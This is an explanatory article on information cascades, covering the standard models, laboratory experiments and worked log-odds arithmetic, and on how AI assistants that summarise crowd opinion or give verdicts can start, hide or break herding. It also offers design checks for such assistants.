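# AI assistants that report what most people think, and the risk of information cascades

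## What an information cascade is, and what an AI reporter changes

An information cascade is a series of choices in which each person rationally copies earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, so the choices stop providing new information. Economists developed the theory in the early 1990s to describe people who observe one another's choices. Many people now learn what others think from an AI assistant instead, which changes who receives the crowd's opinion and in what form.

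An everyday case is Ask Maps, a feature Google added to Google Maps in March 2026 that answers questions about places in conversation. It draws on information about more than 300 million places, including reviews from over 500 million contributors (Ramani, 2026, *Ask anything about any place on Maps with Gemini*). One use is finding a restaurant with a good atmosphere that is quiet enough for conversation (Daniel, 2026, *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*). A visitor to a town can ask for such a restaurant, read a few sentences about what other diners liked, pick a place and perhaps leave a review, which may then feed the answer the next visitor gets. A *crowd report* is an assistant's statement of what other people think or choose, whether it comes as numbers, a ranking or prose.

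If the first few diners happened to prefer the worse restaurant, later diners might correct the mistake or repeat it. The standard cascade model specifies when they repeat it.

### The model, worked through

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, developed the idea independently. In the simplest version, people take turns choosing between two options, A and B. One is better, and at the outset each is equally likely to be that one. Each person has a *private signal*, a piece of evidence that points to the better option with probability q, where q is more than one half. The signals are independent of one another. Everyone can see the *public history*, the record of earlier choices, but not the signals behind it. Everyone wants to choose the better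 option, and nobody gains anything by agreeing with anyone else.

Suppose q is 0.7 and a person whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal. The first person has only their own signal, so they follow it. The second person can infer that signal from the first choice. If their own signal agrees, they make the same choice; if it disagrees, the two cancel out and they follow their own. The first two choices therefore reveal two signals. If those signals differ, the third person is in the same position as the first. If both people chose A, the third person has two signals for A and at most one for B, so they choose A whatever their own signal is. The fourth person understands this and learns nothing from the third choice. They therefore have the same evidence from earlier choices as the third person did, and they also choose A whatever their signal is, as does everyone after them.

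The arithmetic is easier in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true. Even odds have a log-odds of 0, and odds of 7 to 3 have a log-odds of about 0.85 (using natural logarithms). Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. A private signal for A adds log(q/(1−q)), which is 0.85 when q is 0.7, and a signal for B subtracts the same amount. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, use the scale to put private impressions, earlier people's judgments and an AI's prediction into a single sum. For the present example the sums are these:

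| A's lead in the public history | Log-odds for A from the history | After adding a signal for A | After adding a signal for B | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 | Follows own signal |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 0 | Follows own signal |
| 2 or more | 1.69 | 2.54 | 0.85 | Chooses A regardless |

The last row covers every lead of two or more, because choices made after the lead reaches two are copies and add no information. A lead of three hundred built by such copying is worth the same 1.69 as a lead of two.

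We can calculate how often the cascade is right by taking people two at a time, starting from a level score. Both choose correctly with probability q², both choose wrongly with probability (1−q)², and otherwise they split and the score is level again. The cascade is therefore right with probability q²/(q² + (1−q)²). Haddadan and Gao (2026), in *Social Learning of Ranking*, derive an equivalent formula for people who compare pairs of items under the same rule for ties. At q = 0.7, the cascade is right with probability 0.49/0.58, or about 84.5%. Each pair starts a cascade with probability 0.58, so one takes about 3.4 people to form on average. It forms within four people in 82% of cases and within ten in about 99%.

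Now suppose that 101 people with the same signals decide without seeing one another's choices, and somebody counts the votes. The majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. The error shrinks exponentially as more independent people vote, but a cascade stays at 84.5% accuracy however many people join it. That is only slightly more accurate than a majority of five independent people (83.7%). The gap is wider when signals are weaker. At q = 0.6, a cascade is right 69% of the time and a majority of 101 independent people about 98%.

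These figures depend on what undecided people do. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin. The second person then sometimes copies the first by chance, so a cascade can rest on a single real signal, and its accuracy at q = 0.7 drops to about 75%. If undecided people always sided with the crowd, the second person would copy the first every time and the cascade would be right 70% of the time, no better than one person alone. Banerjee has undecided people follow their own signal because this keeps herding to a minimum, so the 84.5% figure, which uses that rule, is the favourable case.

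Banerjee's example has two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and 100 diners. Everyone starts out thinking A is slightly more likely to be better, 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of the diners have signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner's signal for B cancels out the first diner's signal for A, so the second diner falls back on the initial odds and also goes to A. Everyone else does the same, although the pooled evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. No one has made a mistake in reasoning. The second diner made the best choice they could for themselves, but that choice hid their signal from the 98 people behind them. Banerjee calls this harm to others the "herd externality".

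### Uniform choices and uniform beliefs

*Herding* is when many people make the same choice after seeing others make it, and a cascade is only one cause of it. People may also herd because they want to fit in, fear punishment for standing out, or gain directly from doing what others do, as drivers gain from keeping to the same side of the road. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch argue that conformity from these other causes becomes harder to break as more people join. A cascade does not, because the later choices add no evidence. Someone who conforms to fit in will also keep conforming after learning that the crowd is wrong, while someone in a cascade will switch.

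A well-founded consensus looks the same from outside as an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), compares cascades with the case where people can see earlier private signals as well as earlier choices. These people also end up making the same choice, but their pool of evidence keeps growing and they almost surely settle on the better option. A tally of 1,000 to 0 could come from either process. The two differ in how many private signals went into the tally, which the tally doesn't show.

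People in a cascade can also hold different beliefs. At q = 0.7, in a cascade on A, someone with a private signal for A puts the chance that A is better at 93%, and someone with a signal for B puts it at 70%, so both choose A. If the cascade happens to be wrong, 70% of the people who join it hold evidence against it. An observer could soon find the error by asking them what they had noticed for themselves, but would never find it by watching only their choices. A longer run doesn't make anyone more convinced, because rational people know the later choices are uninformative and stop updating once the herd has formed, as Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*.

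A small amount of new public evidence can break a cascade. Suppose an inspector publishes a finding in favour of B that is no more reliable than one diner's private signal. The public evidence for A falls from 1.69 to 0.85. Diners whose own signals favour B now have equal evidence for A and B, so they follow their signals, and choices begin to carry information again. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated the effect of such findings over 1,000 people, with q at 0.75 and their own rules for ties. Without public findings, the crowd was in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one finding per 1,000 people raised this to 86%, and ten raised it to 98%.

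One possible example of a cascade reversing comes from a New Mexico village where farmers adopted a hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 after the villagers decided it tasted worse. The speed fits a cascade, but the villagers had eaten the maize by then, so learning from experience could explain the reversal equally well. Experimenters have since produced cascades in the laboratory, where they control what each person knows.

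### Three kinds of crowd report

An *exact count* gives the number of people on each side. In the two-option model, it is as useful to the next person as the full public history. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch note that a person who knows only the difference between the number of adoptions and rejections would choose just as they would after watching everybody.

A *prose summary of collected opinions* condenses real comments or reviews into a few sentences. Ask Maps produces these summaries, as do shopping and travel sites. Reddit has merged its search with Reddit Answers, an AI tool that uses its users' discussions to answer questions; Search Engine Land's *Reddit says 80 million people now use its search weekly* gives the figure for the two combined. Such summaries often leave out the numbers, so "Most visitors recommend A" could mean 51 visitors in 100 or 95 in 100.

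Prose can still convey evidence that a count leaves out. A reviewer who writes that the fish was stale reveals a private signal, and in the model, cascades form only because such signals stay hidden. A summary that accurately reported the evidence on both sides would protect against cascades better than an exact count.

Current summarisers have a bias that works against this. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each question from people in the United States and asked them whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. On the two questions the researchers examined, every language model tested wrote summaries that represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes how even prompting methods designed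 to reduce majority bias may favour the dominant view if the answers they draw out of the material mostly reflect it.

A *chatbot's impression* is an answer to "what do most people think?" that a language model produces from its training data. No one collected opinions for the purpose, so there is no tally to check. Researchers have tried to get whole opinion distributions from models this way. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) tests one approach, in which the model answers a survey question many times in the role of individual respondents and the researchers pool the answers.

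Simulated survey results can look far more unanimous than the population is. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated respondents with real answers to the World Values Survey. The simulated answers varied less on every item, and on the acceptability of violence against other people they were all the same, though the real answers varied. A chatbot that gives a one-line impression of public opinion is not running a simulated survey, so applying this finding to it is an inference. If the finding does apply, users will be told that people agree when they don't.

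### What the reporter changes

An assistant makes no difference when diners on a short street can all see how full each restaurant is and have watched it fill. They already know which restaurant is ahead without an accurate count from the assistant, and any cascade was under way without it.

Most people who ask an assistant have not seen what others chose, and many would otherwise have decided alone. If 101 diners each decide alone and each is right 70% of the time, the majority choice is almost never wrong. If each diner instead sees a live, accurate count of the choices so far, the later diners are right about 84.5% of the time, but the majority is right no more often than they are. An assistant can therefore improve nearly every user's choice while making the majority in its record a less reliable guide. A satisfaction survey or a comparison with unaided users would show only the improvement.

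A few people who don't see a crowd report can keep a wrong herd from lasting. In Wolitzky's example, every hundredth person sees only their own signal, and everybody knows this. These people act on their own evidence, and the rest eventually learn the truth from their choices. Before AI assistants, people who did not look up what others thought may have played this role without anyone planning it, although later people would also have had to know which choices were theirs. An assistant that tells every user what most people think removes this independent group.

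An assistant that leaves out numbers can start a cascade too early. Suppose one diner has chosen A, and a second has a signal for B. If the assistant gives the exact count of one to nil, the second diner's evidence is evenly balanced, and they follow their own signal. If it says only "people prefer A", they have to guess how many people do, and they will copy if they imagine a lead of two or more. The cascade then rests on the first diner's signal alone. Leaving out dissent has a similar effect. If three diners have chosen A and two have chosen B, the lead of one should not override anybody's own evidence, but a summary that mentions only the three makes the lead look like three.

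Readers may also trust the report more than the opinions behind it deserve. Lu and colleagues analyzed data from an experiment in which people judged news stories with the help of an AI prediction. One AI prediction moved people about as much as 3.5 earlier judgments by peers when they saw it after forming a first impression, and about as much as six when they saw it before. The average participant gave the AI only half the weight of their own impression. This AI gave its own verdict on the news, and a report of what a crowd thinks might carry more or less weight. But if readers treated a crowd report the same way, a summary of one or two reviews would influence them more than the reviews themselves.

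The last change is that a report can include choices that earlier reports influenced. Suppose two diners happen to choose A, the assistant reports it, and the next 98 diners follow. The next report accurately gives the count as 100 to nil. That count still reflects only two private signals, with a combined log-odds of 1.69, but a reader who mistakes it for 100 independent opinions will arrive at 84.7. Lu and colleagues prove that the overconfidence of an observer who makes this mistake grows in proportion to the number of people who have chosen. How quickly new choices enter a report depends on the kind of report. A live count can include a choice within seconds, while a chatbot's impression changes only when developers train a new model on newer text.

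An accurate number does not prevent this miscounting, because it does not show how many people made up their minds before they saw an earlier report. Ordinary cascades can be corrected because they are fragile, and the miscounting also removes that fragility. The inspector's finding in favour of B is enough to reopen the question for a reader who puts the public evidence at 1.69, but even a dozen more findings like it would not change the mind of a reader who puts it at 84.7.

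## Checking whether the setting allows a cascade

The two-restaurant model has five features that make a lasting mistake possible. There are few options, private signals have limited strength, people see others' choices but not the reasons or results, they decide one after another, and almost nobody decides alone. Changing any of these can prevent a wrong cascade or make it less likely, so a designer can assess much of the risk by checking for these features before building the assistant.

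### Few options

A choice between restaurants A and B reveals little of what the diner knows. Someone who thinks A is 51% likely to be better and someone who is 99% sure of it both choose A. If diners could answer on a fine scale, slightly different evidence would lead to slightly different answers, and later diners could infer the evidence from the answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey that cascades do not occur when people's actions respond to every change in their private signals.

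Adding a few options does not always help. In one of the survey's examples, the truth is either 0 or 1, each person picks a number from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the square of the distance between their number and the truth. Signals are right 70% of the time. If 0 and 1 are the only options, the first person follows their signal, as in the restaurant model. If ½ is also available, the first person picks it whatever their signal is, because it guarantees a penalty of 0.25, while following the signal has an expected penalty of 0.3. That choice reveals nothing, so everyone else picks ½ too. With five evenly spaced options, choices keep revealing signals until one side leads by four signals instead of two, and the resulting cascade is right about 97% of the time instead of 84.5%. Weak signals need a much finer scale. If signals are right only 51% of the time, 49 options do no better than three.

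A fine scale also fails to prevent a cascade if only an exact answer counts. In Banerjee's original model, people can choose any point on a line, but a near miss earns nothing, so copying someone exactly is better than adjusting their answer slightly.

A designer can check this condition by imagining two users whose evidence differs slightly and asking whether they would leave different entries in the record. The assistant's report must also preserve that difference. If an assistant collects numerical estimates but reports only that most people guessed over 500, it reduces the estimates to two categories, those over 500 and the rest.

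### Private signals of limited strength

In the restaurant model, a lead of two outweighs any diner's signal because all signals are equally strong. Suppose instead that signals vary in strength without any upper limit. An occasional diner, for example, may have worked in both kitchens. However long the run on A has been, someone will eventually have strong enough evidence to choose B. Everyone else knows that only strong evidence could lead to that choice, so it shifts public opinion much more than another visit to A would. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that wrong herds can arise if and only if there is a limit to how strong private signals can be.

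They also showed that a herd can form without a cascade. Suppose private signals alone can put the chance that A is better anywhere between 25% and 75%. As more people in a row choose A, the next person needs a stronger signal to choose B. A strong enough signal is always possible, but the chance of receiving one falls so fast that from some point on nobody does. Economists call this a *limit cascade*, and in practice it looks the same as an ordinary cascade.

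Signals of unlimited strength guarantee the right result only in the long run, and the expected time to reach it can be infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that no data could distinguish a setting where decisive evidence is extremely rare from one where it never occurs. A more practical check is to estimate how many users in a thousand know enough to outweigh the crowd, and whether other users would notice if one of them dissented. If one answer leads by two and each signal is correct with probability q = 0.7, a user needs evidence more than 84.5% reliable to outweigh that lead.

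### Visible choices, hidden reasons and outcomes

Hidden reasons are a bigger problem when people want different things. Smith and Sørensen (2000) describe *confounded learning*, in which people with different preferences keep splitting between two options indefinitely and nobody can tell for certain from the record which option suits them. If some diners want quiet and others want a lively room, a steady 60–40 split between two restaurants may reflect the mix of diners more than the quality of the food. A designer can check whether the record shows what each person wanted.

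Extra public evidence can do harm if it comes too early, even though letting people see outcomes, so that diners who had a bad meal could warn the others, seems an obvious remedy. Suppose a critic who is right 71% of the time publishes a verdict before anyone has chosen, and diners' own signals are right 70% of the time. The first diner follows the critic whatever their own signal is, and so does everyone else. Because no diner ever uses their own signal, they are all right 71% of the time, whereas later diners would have been right 84.5% of the time without the critic. The inspector's finding in the earlier example helped because it came after a cascade had formed. An assistant that gives its own verdict to every early user could have the same effect as the critic.

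Another weakness of ratings is that only buyers leave them. In *Information Cascades with Informative Ratings*, Conlon, Healy and Yoon (2016) tested Yoon's theoretical prediction that ratings can hurt buyers when the product is good. In their experiment, private signals were right five times in nine and ratings four times in seven, which makes a signal worth 0.22 in log-odds and a rating 0.29. Suppose the first customer has a good signal, buys, has a bad experience and leaves a bad rating. The second has a bad signal and passes. Without the rating, the two choices would cancel out and the third customer would follow their own signal. With it, the public evidence against the product is 0.29, which outweighs a good signal of 0.22, so the third customer passes and so does everyone after them. Because nobody is buying, no new ratings arrive to correct the mistake. This happens to a good product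 within two customers about 11% of the time. By contrast, a bad product that people keep buying collects bad ratings until they stop.

The experimenters put students in groups of eight or nine. Students who bought the product won or lost 20 points depending on its quality, plus a random amount that could make a good product seem bad. Students who passed earned nothing. In some sessions, all later students could see buyers' truthful ratings.

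The students bought too often for a fair test of the prediction. Without ratings, buying and passing cascades should have been about equally common, but there were 0.82 buying cascades per round and only 0.22 passing ones. Ratings made the ratio less lopsided, at 1.03 to 0.40, and shortened the average buying cascade from 3.22 decisions to 2.24. They made no detectable difference to how often groups wrongly rejected a good product. Conlon and colleagues estimate that students favoured buying as much as if they had thought the product 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to be good. They suggest that students may have found passing dull. People who pass on a restaurant usually eat at another one, so a designer shouldn't expect boredom with passing to bring in customers.

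Organ transplants may be a real example of the trap. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. The next patient can't learn from a refusal how well the kidney would have worked. A designer can check for this problem by listing what information each option, including doing nothing, adds to the record.

### Decisions made in turn

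A cascade can only form when people choose in turn, because people who choose at the same moment cannot copy one another. The order can then matter as much as the evidence. If the first diner is known to have a slightly more accurate signal than everyone else, every later diner defers to them, and the whole crowd relies on one signal. If that diner goes second instead, no cascade starts immediately. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts use a similar order today.

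When people can choose when to decide, each has a reason to wait and learn from the others, so the first recorded choices may come from a small, unusual group. A designer should find out who chooses early and how many people usually choose between updates to the report, since people choosing between the same two updates cannot respond to one another through it.

An old cascade may also break because people suspect that circumstances have changed. In one example in the survey, there is a 5% chance that the better option switches after the first hundred people have chosen. That possibility is enough to make the next person go back to following their own signal, and the herd reverses about 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the better option switches. A sudden swing in a crowd report is therefore weak evidence that the restaurant has changed.

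### Too few people deciding alone

The few independent people who rescue everyone else in Wolitzky's example need a reason to gather evidence. If obtaining a private signal takes even a little effort, people eventually stop doing it once the public record is good enough. Learning then stops, even if there was no limit to how strong private signals could be. Reading two menus and a page of reviews takes a few minutes, while asking an assistant takes seconds.

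In *Information choice in a social learning experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019), participants guessed which of two states was true. Before guessing, each could see either a private signal or the guesses of the people before them, but not both. In theory, the first three people in a group of four should take the private signal and the fourth should look at the earlier guesses. The third should not look because the two earlier guesses may contradict each other and so give no information about the true state. Most participants in third position looked anyway. Some people also guessed against the evidence they had seen, so the private signal was the better choice in every position.

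Duffy and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that charged for information. In one, the crowd's choices were free and people bought too many private signals, while in the other, private signals were free and people paid too much to see others' choices. Because people overbought whatever was for sale, predicting users' behaviour from either experiment alone would be risky. Duffy and colleagues charged for neither, which is closer to an assistant that offers a summary beside a link to the original reviews. Their participants who guessed second took private signals more often in a group of four than in a pair, where nobody would see their guess.

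A designer can measure this condition by counting how many users look at the item itself without having seen the report first. If hardly anyone does, the record contains few independent choices.

### What people do in urn experiments

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the model into a game. Six players took turns privately seeing a ball drawn from a hidden urn and then publicly guessing which of two urns was being used. The ball pointed to the right urn two times in three, and correct guesses earned money. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, later found that a cascade formed and lasted to the final player in 64% of the sequences it reanalysed, and formed but then broke in another 27%. Players whose own ball contradicted a cascade guessed against it more than a quarter of the time.

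That last figure makes it unclear whether players were reasoning as the theory assumes. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this experimentally and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better than rational updating did.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments to measure how strong the evidence must be before people abandon their own signal. A player who cares only about being right should abandon the signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right. The average player waited until the odds against the signal were more than 2 to 1, and most players failed to follow others when that was the better choice.

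Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argue that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated the bias. Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told players the true figures. Random error in those estimates can make even players with correct beliefs look stubborn. Using the true figures and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that people switched to following others when the chance that their own signal was wrong reached 61% (odds of about 1.6 to 1), compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. People followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, up from Weizsäcker's 44%. They still earned 87% of what was possible in those cases, because many of their mistakes lost them little money.

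The corrected switching point of 1.6 to 1 gives a rough idea of when people will follow a small lead. In the basic model, if the crowd leads by two and your own signal disagrees, the odds that your signal is wrong are q to 1−q, where q is the chance that any one signal is right. Those odds are 1.25 to 1 when signals are right five times in nine, 2 to 1 when they are right two times in three, and 3 to 1 when they are right three times in four. The average person would therefore keep to their own signal in the first case and follow the crowd in the other two. Earlier players' mistakes make the true odds somewhat lower.

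Goeree and colleagues' own experiments fit this pattern. They ran the urn game with 20 or 40 players in a sequence, long enough to see what happened after a cascade formed. A cascade formed and held to the end in only 17 of the 206 sequences with 20 players and 8 of the 116 with 40. More accurate private signals made cascades last longer, probably because people had better reason to believe the crowd. Cascades held to the end in 5 of 172 sequences when signals were right five times in nine, and in 20 of 150 when they were right two times in three. In a single extra session with signals right three times in four, they held in 28 of 30.

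Cascades tended to improve after they broke. In 84% of breaks, the person who went against the crowd had a signal that contradicted it, so the break revealed real evidence, and most people who chose next followed their own signals. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in more than 21% of cases, while a broken right cascade was followed by a wrong one in fewer than 6%. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, but make fewer when they have more to lose. In this model, every choice carries some information, and public opinion eventually reaches the truth.

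Wrong cascades may correct themselves too late for a designer's purposes, since nearly four in five of those that broke formed again on the same wrong answer. The players also saw every guess in order as it was made. A user told only that most people chose A would not see that one recent person chose B, so such a report could remove much of the self-correction found in the laboratory.

### Task difficulty and group size

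The urn game gives each person one decision and no feedback until the end. An online experiment with 699 people used a task closer to everyday learning. It was scheduled to run for at least 70 rounds, and in each round participants chose one of three slot machines that paid small, variable sums. Of the participants, 126 played alone and the rest played in groups of up to 27, where they saw how many others had chosen each machine. After round 40, one of the poor machines became the best without warning. The experimenters made the task harder by bringing the machines' average payouts closer together.

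The researchers described copying with two numbers. The first is the weight people give to others' choices over their own experience, which rose with group size. The second is an exponent for how strongly copiers favour the majority. With an exponent of 1, a machine chosen by twice as many people is twice as attractive to a copier, and with an exponent of 3 it is eight times as attractive. The average exponent was 1.65 in the easy task, 3.00 in the moderate one and 2.67 in the hardest.

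In the easy version of the task, larger groups adapted better than small ones after the best machine changed. In the moderate version, they were more likely to keep choosing the old favourite, and for a few rounds after the change, people in groups did worse than people playing alone. When the experimenters simulated the task using the copying habits they had measured, large groups beat small ones 59.5% of the time after the change in the easy version, but small groups beat large ones 69.5% of the time in the moderate version. Group size made little difference in the hardest version, where more people chose almost at random or avoided the majority's choice.

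Everyone kept learning from their own winnings, so these were not textbook cascades. The experiment still suggests that a designer should worry more about cascades when a question is hard enough to make people follow the majority and the right answer can change. Crowd reports can describe thousands of people, but the experiment doesn't show whether copying keeps rising in groups larger than 27.

### Whether self-trust prevents the problem

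Self-trust makes cascades more accurate but does not always prevent them, though the urn experiments could be read as evidence that people trust themselves too much for textbook cascades to matter. In the basic model with q = 0.6, suppose everyone abandons their own signal only when the odds against it reach 1.6 to 1. They will then resist a lead of two and give in at three, and the cascade will be right 77% of the time instead of 69%.

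But people don't trust themselves too much in every setting. Duffy and colleagues argue that the usual urn game makes excessive self-trust look more general than it is. After the first few players, following the crowd is nearly always right, so most of the mistakes people can make are failures to follow it. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) found people following the crowd when they should not have. Some participants had strong signals, right 18 times in 21, and watched a line of players whose signals were right 14 times in 21. A run of identical guesses in that line reflected at most two signals, which gave odds of about 4 to 1, while a strong signal gave odds of 6 to 1. People with strong signals should therefore have ignored any run. On average, they followed the crowd when the guesses against them outnumbered those for them by at least four, and they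 would have earned more if they had never seen the guesses. People with weak signals made the opposite mistake and relied on their own signals for too long.

A crowd does worst when the people best placed to correct it are the ones who give way to the majority view. Average self-trust across all users can hide this problem, because it doesn't show which users give way.

Outcomes can depend on early choices even if only some people copy. Suppose a fraction c of people choose whichever option is ahead, and everyone else follows their own signal, which is right with probability q. If the wrong option is ahead, the next person chooses it with probability c + (1−c)(1−q). This is more than one half whenever c is greater than 1 − 1/(2q), and the wrong option can then stay ahead indefinitely. The threshold is 29% copying at q = 0.7 and 17% at q = 0.6.

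If half of the people copy and q is 0.7, a right option that stays ahead will settle at about 85% of choices and a wrong one at about 65%. Someone who knew c and q could tell from the tally which had happened, but not if they learned only that most people chose A. The Music Lab experiment ran the same song market in several separate groups. The popularity rankings were only weakly correlated between groups, although no group settled on a single song.

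### Two settings compared

The table applies these checks to choosing between two restaurants and to estimating how many people will attend a street festival.

| Check | Choosing a restaurant | Estimating festival attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Does slightly different evidence lead to a different answer? | Usually not, since a diner picks A or B | Yes, if the record keeps the numbers and close answers count |
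| Does anyone have evidence strong enough to outweigh the crowd? | Rarely | Sometimes, such as a person who knows the advance bookings |
| Can later people see reasons and outcomes for every option? | Only from reviews, and an empty restaurant gets none | Reasons if the organiser asks for them; the final count tests every estimate, but only afterwards |
| Do people want the same thing? | Only partly, since tastes differ | Yes, they all want the closest number |
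| Do people have to decide in turn? | Mostly, since they dine on different evenings | No, the organiser can collect every estimate before showing any |
| Do enough people decide alone? | Not if nearly everyone asks the assistant first | Yes, if the organiser collects estimates first |

The restaurant assistant needs safeguards from the start. Its designer cannot give diners a continuous choice or make them all eat on the same night. The designer can still ask reviewers for reasons, record who chose before seeing a report, and watch for restaurants that have stopped receiving reviews.

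The festival is much safer, though a few design decisions could change that. A prize for the exact number would give people a reason to copy an earlier guess instead of adjusting it. If the assistant reported only that most people expect more than 5,000 visitors, users wouldn't see how far above or below that figure the estimates were. Even a running average of exact estimates could mislead people if they moved their own estimates towards it and the assistant then counted those as new evidence.

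## Estimating whether people will follow the AI over their own judgment

The restaurant critic in the earlier example was right only one percentage point more often than an ordinary diner, yet every diner followed the critic. An AI assistant that gives all its users the same answer can have the same effect if they give that answer enough weight compared with their own evidence. Lu and colleagues worked out the point at which users follow the answer over their own evidence, and used experimental data to estimate how close people come to it.

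### The deference threshold

Their model adds one step to the restaurant example. Before choosing, every diner sees the same AI statement about which restaurant is better. The statement is a *shared signal*, one piece of evidence shown to many people, so diners who agree because of it have not reached their conclusions independently.

Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, private signals are right 70% of the time, and the AI's statement favours A. The statement adds 1.10 to the log-odds for A, and a private signal adds or subtracts 0.85. If the first diner's own signal favours B, the log-odds are still 0.25 in favour of A, so they go to A. As with the critic, everyone after them also goes to A whatever their own signal, so the record of choices contains no information about private signals.

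The *deference threshold* is the point at which one AI statement outweighs a person's private signal. Lu and colleagues call it the "Gateway". If the AI is right with probability α and a private signal is right with probability q, one AI statement is worth log(α/(1−α)) ÷ log(q/(1−q)) private signals. People defer when this ratio is at least one, which happens when α is at least q. In the example the ratio is 1.3. People's behaviour depends on how accurate they believe the AI to be. If they think it is right 75% of the time, they will all follow it even if it is right only 55% of the time.

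Lu and colleagues study an AI that gives its own verdict on news stories rather than reporting what most people think. The arithmetic also applies to any statement that everyone sees and that stays the same while they choose, such as a chatbot's impression of public opinion. It applies less well to a live count, which changes with every choice and repeats evidence already in the record.

People may be more likely to follow an AI over their own judgment when it reports what most people think than when it gives its own verdict. A reader who takes "most people prefer A" to mean that two more people independently chose A than chose the alternative gives the report twice the weight of their own judgment.

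### What a crowd gains and loses by deferring

Now suppose that users treat the AI's statement as weaker evidence than a private signal. The statement again favours A, and the first diner follows their own signal. If that signal favours A, the statement and the first choice together outweigh any later diner's signal, and a cascade on A begins. If it favours B, the public evidence leans slightly towards B, and the second diner also follows their own signal. A second signal for B starts a cascade on B, while a signal for A returns the public evidence to its starting point. The crowd therefore rejects the AI's answer only if the signals against it outnumber the signals for it by two.

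When the AI is right, the crowd ends up right with probability q/(1−q+q²). When the AI is wrong, the crowd corrects it with probability q²/(1−q+q²). With q at 0.7, the results are as follows:

| | Everyone defers to the AI | Everyone treats it as weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd is right when the AI is right | 100% | 89% |
| Crowd is right when the AI is wrong | 0% | 62% |
| Overall, if the AI is right 55% of the time | 55% | 77% |
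| Overall, if the AI is right 75% of the time | 75% | 82% |
| Overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time | 90% | 86% |

Deferring to the AI preserves all its correct statements but corrects none of its wrong ones. Deferring gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time, which is how often two agreeing private signals are right. This is because the two columns differ only when the private signals against the AI outnumber those supporting it by two, and rejecting the AI is then a mistake only if its statement is stronger evidence than two signals. The required accuracy rises with the harm done by wrong answers, to about 94% if passing on a wrong AI answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

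Improving an AI can therefore make the crowd less accurate. Suppose people know exactly how accurate the AI is. When its accuracy rises from just under 70% to just over 70%, they switch from treating its answer as weak evidence to deferring to it, and the crowd's accuracy falls from about 81% to 70%.

Lu and colleagues assume that people whose evidence is evenly balanced side with the public evidence, whereas the opening example uses a different rule for ties. The choice of rule doesn't affect the table, where no ties arise, but it does affect the comparison with having no AI. Under their rule, a crowd without AI is right only 70% of the time, so an AI that is right 75% of the time is an improvement. Under the opening example's rule, a crowd without AI is right 84.5% of the time, and the same AI makes the crowd less accurate even if people treat it as weak evidence.

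### What the agreement is worth

When users agree with an AI, observers can miscount the evidence in the way described earlier. If ten users have deferred to the AI, an observer who counts them as ten independent people, each right 70% of the time, will put the odds that they are right at almost 4,800 to 1. The real odds are 3 to 1, because the only evidence is one statement from an AI that is right 75% of the time. In log-odds, the observer's error after N users is 0.85N − 1.10, so it grows without limit as more users defer.

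If users treat the AI as weak evidence, the record contains only a few private signals. At q = 0.7, an average of 1.6 signals enter the record before a cascade when the AI is right and 2.2 when it is wrong. Once the cascade starts, the observer's error grows as fast as when everyone defers.

A tally can also mislead if the AI's statement comes late. Lu and colleagues simulated groups of 50 people in which the statement appeared partway through the sequence. An AI that was right 85% of the time redirected everyone who came after it. But if its statement appeared in the second half, the majority still reflected the earlier herd, so the tally favoured an option that new users might no longer be choosing.

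### How much weight people gave an AI

Lu and colleagues tested the model on data from an earlier experiment (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022, *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*), in which 538 people judged whether short news stories about COVID-19 were real or fake. The experiment arranged people into 480 sequences, most 11 people long. Each person made a first judgment, saw the final judgments of everyone before them in the sequence, and then made a final judgment that later people saw. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, people saw an AI's verdict together with the story, and in the rest they saw it after their first judgment. The AI was right about 75% of the stories, but the experimenters did not tell participants this.

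People's own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, so one AI verdict gave as much evidence as about 18 of them. Rational people who knew both figures would always have followed the AI. But the first person in a sequence agreed with it only about 65% of the time. Everyone agreed with it in only 4% of sequences when the verdict came first and 12% when it came later. The AI still had a large effect on the majority, which was right in 71% of sequences when the AI was right and in only 33% to 38% when it was wrong. Without AI, the majority was right in about 54% of sequences.

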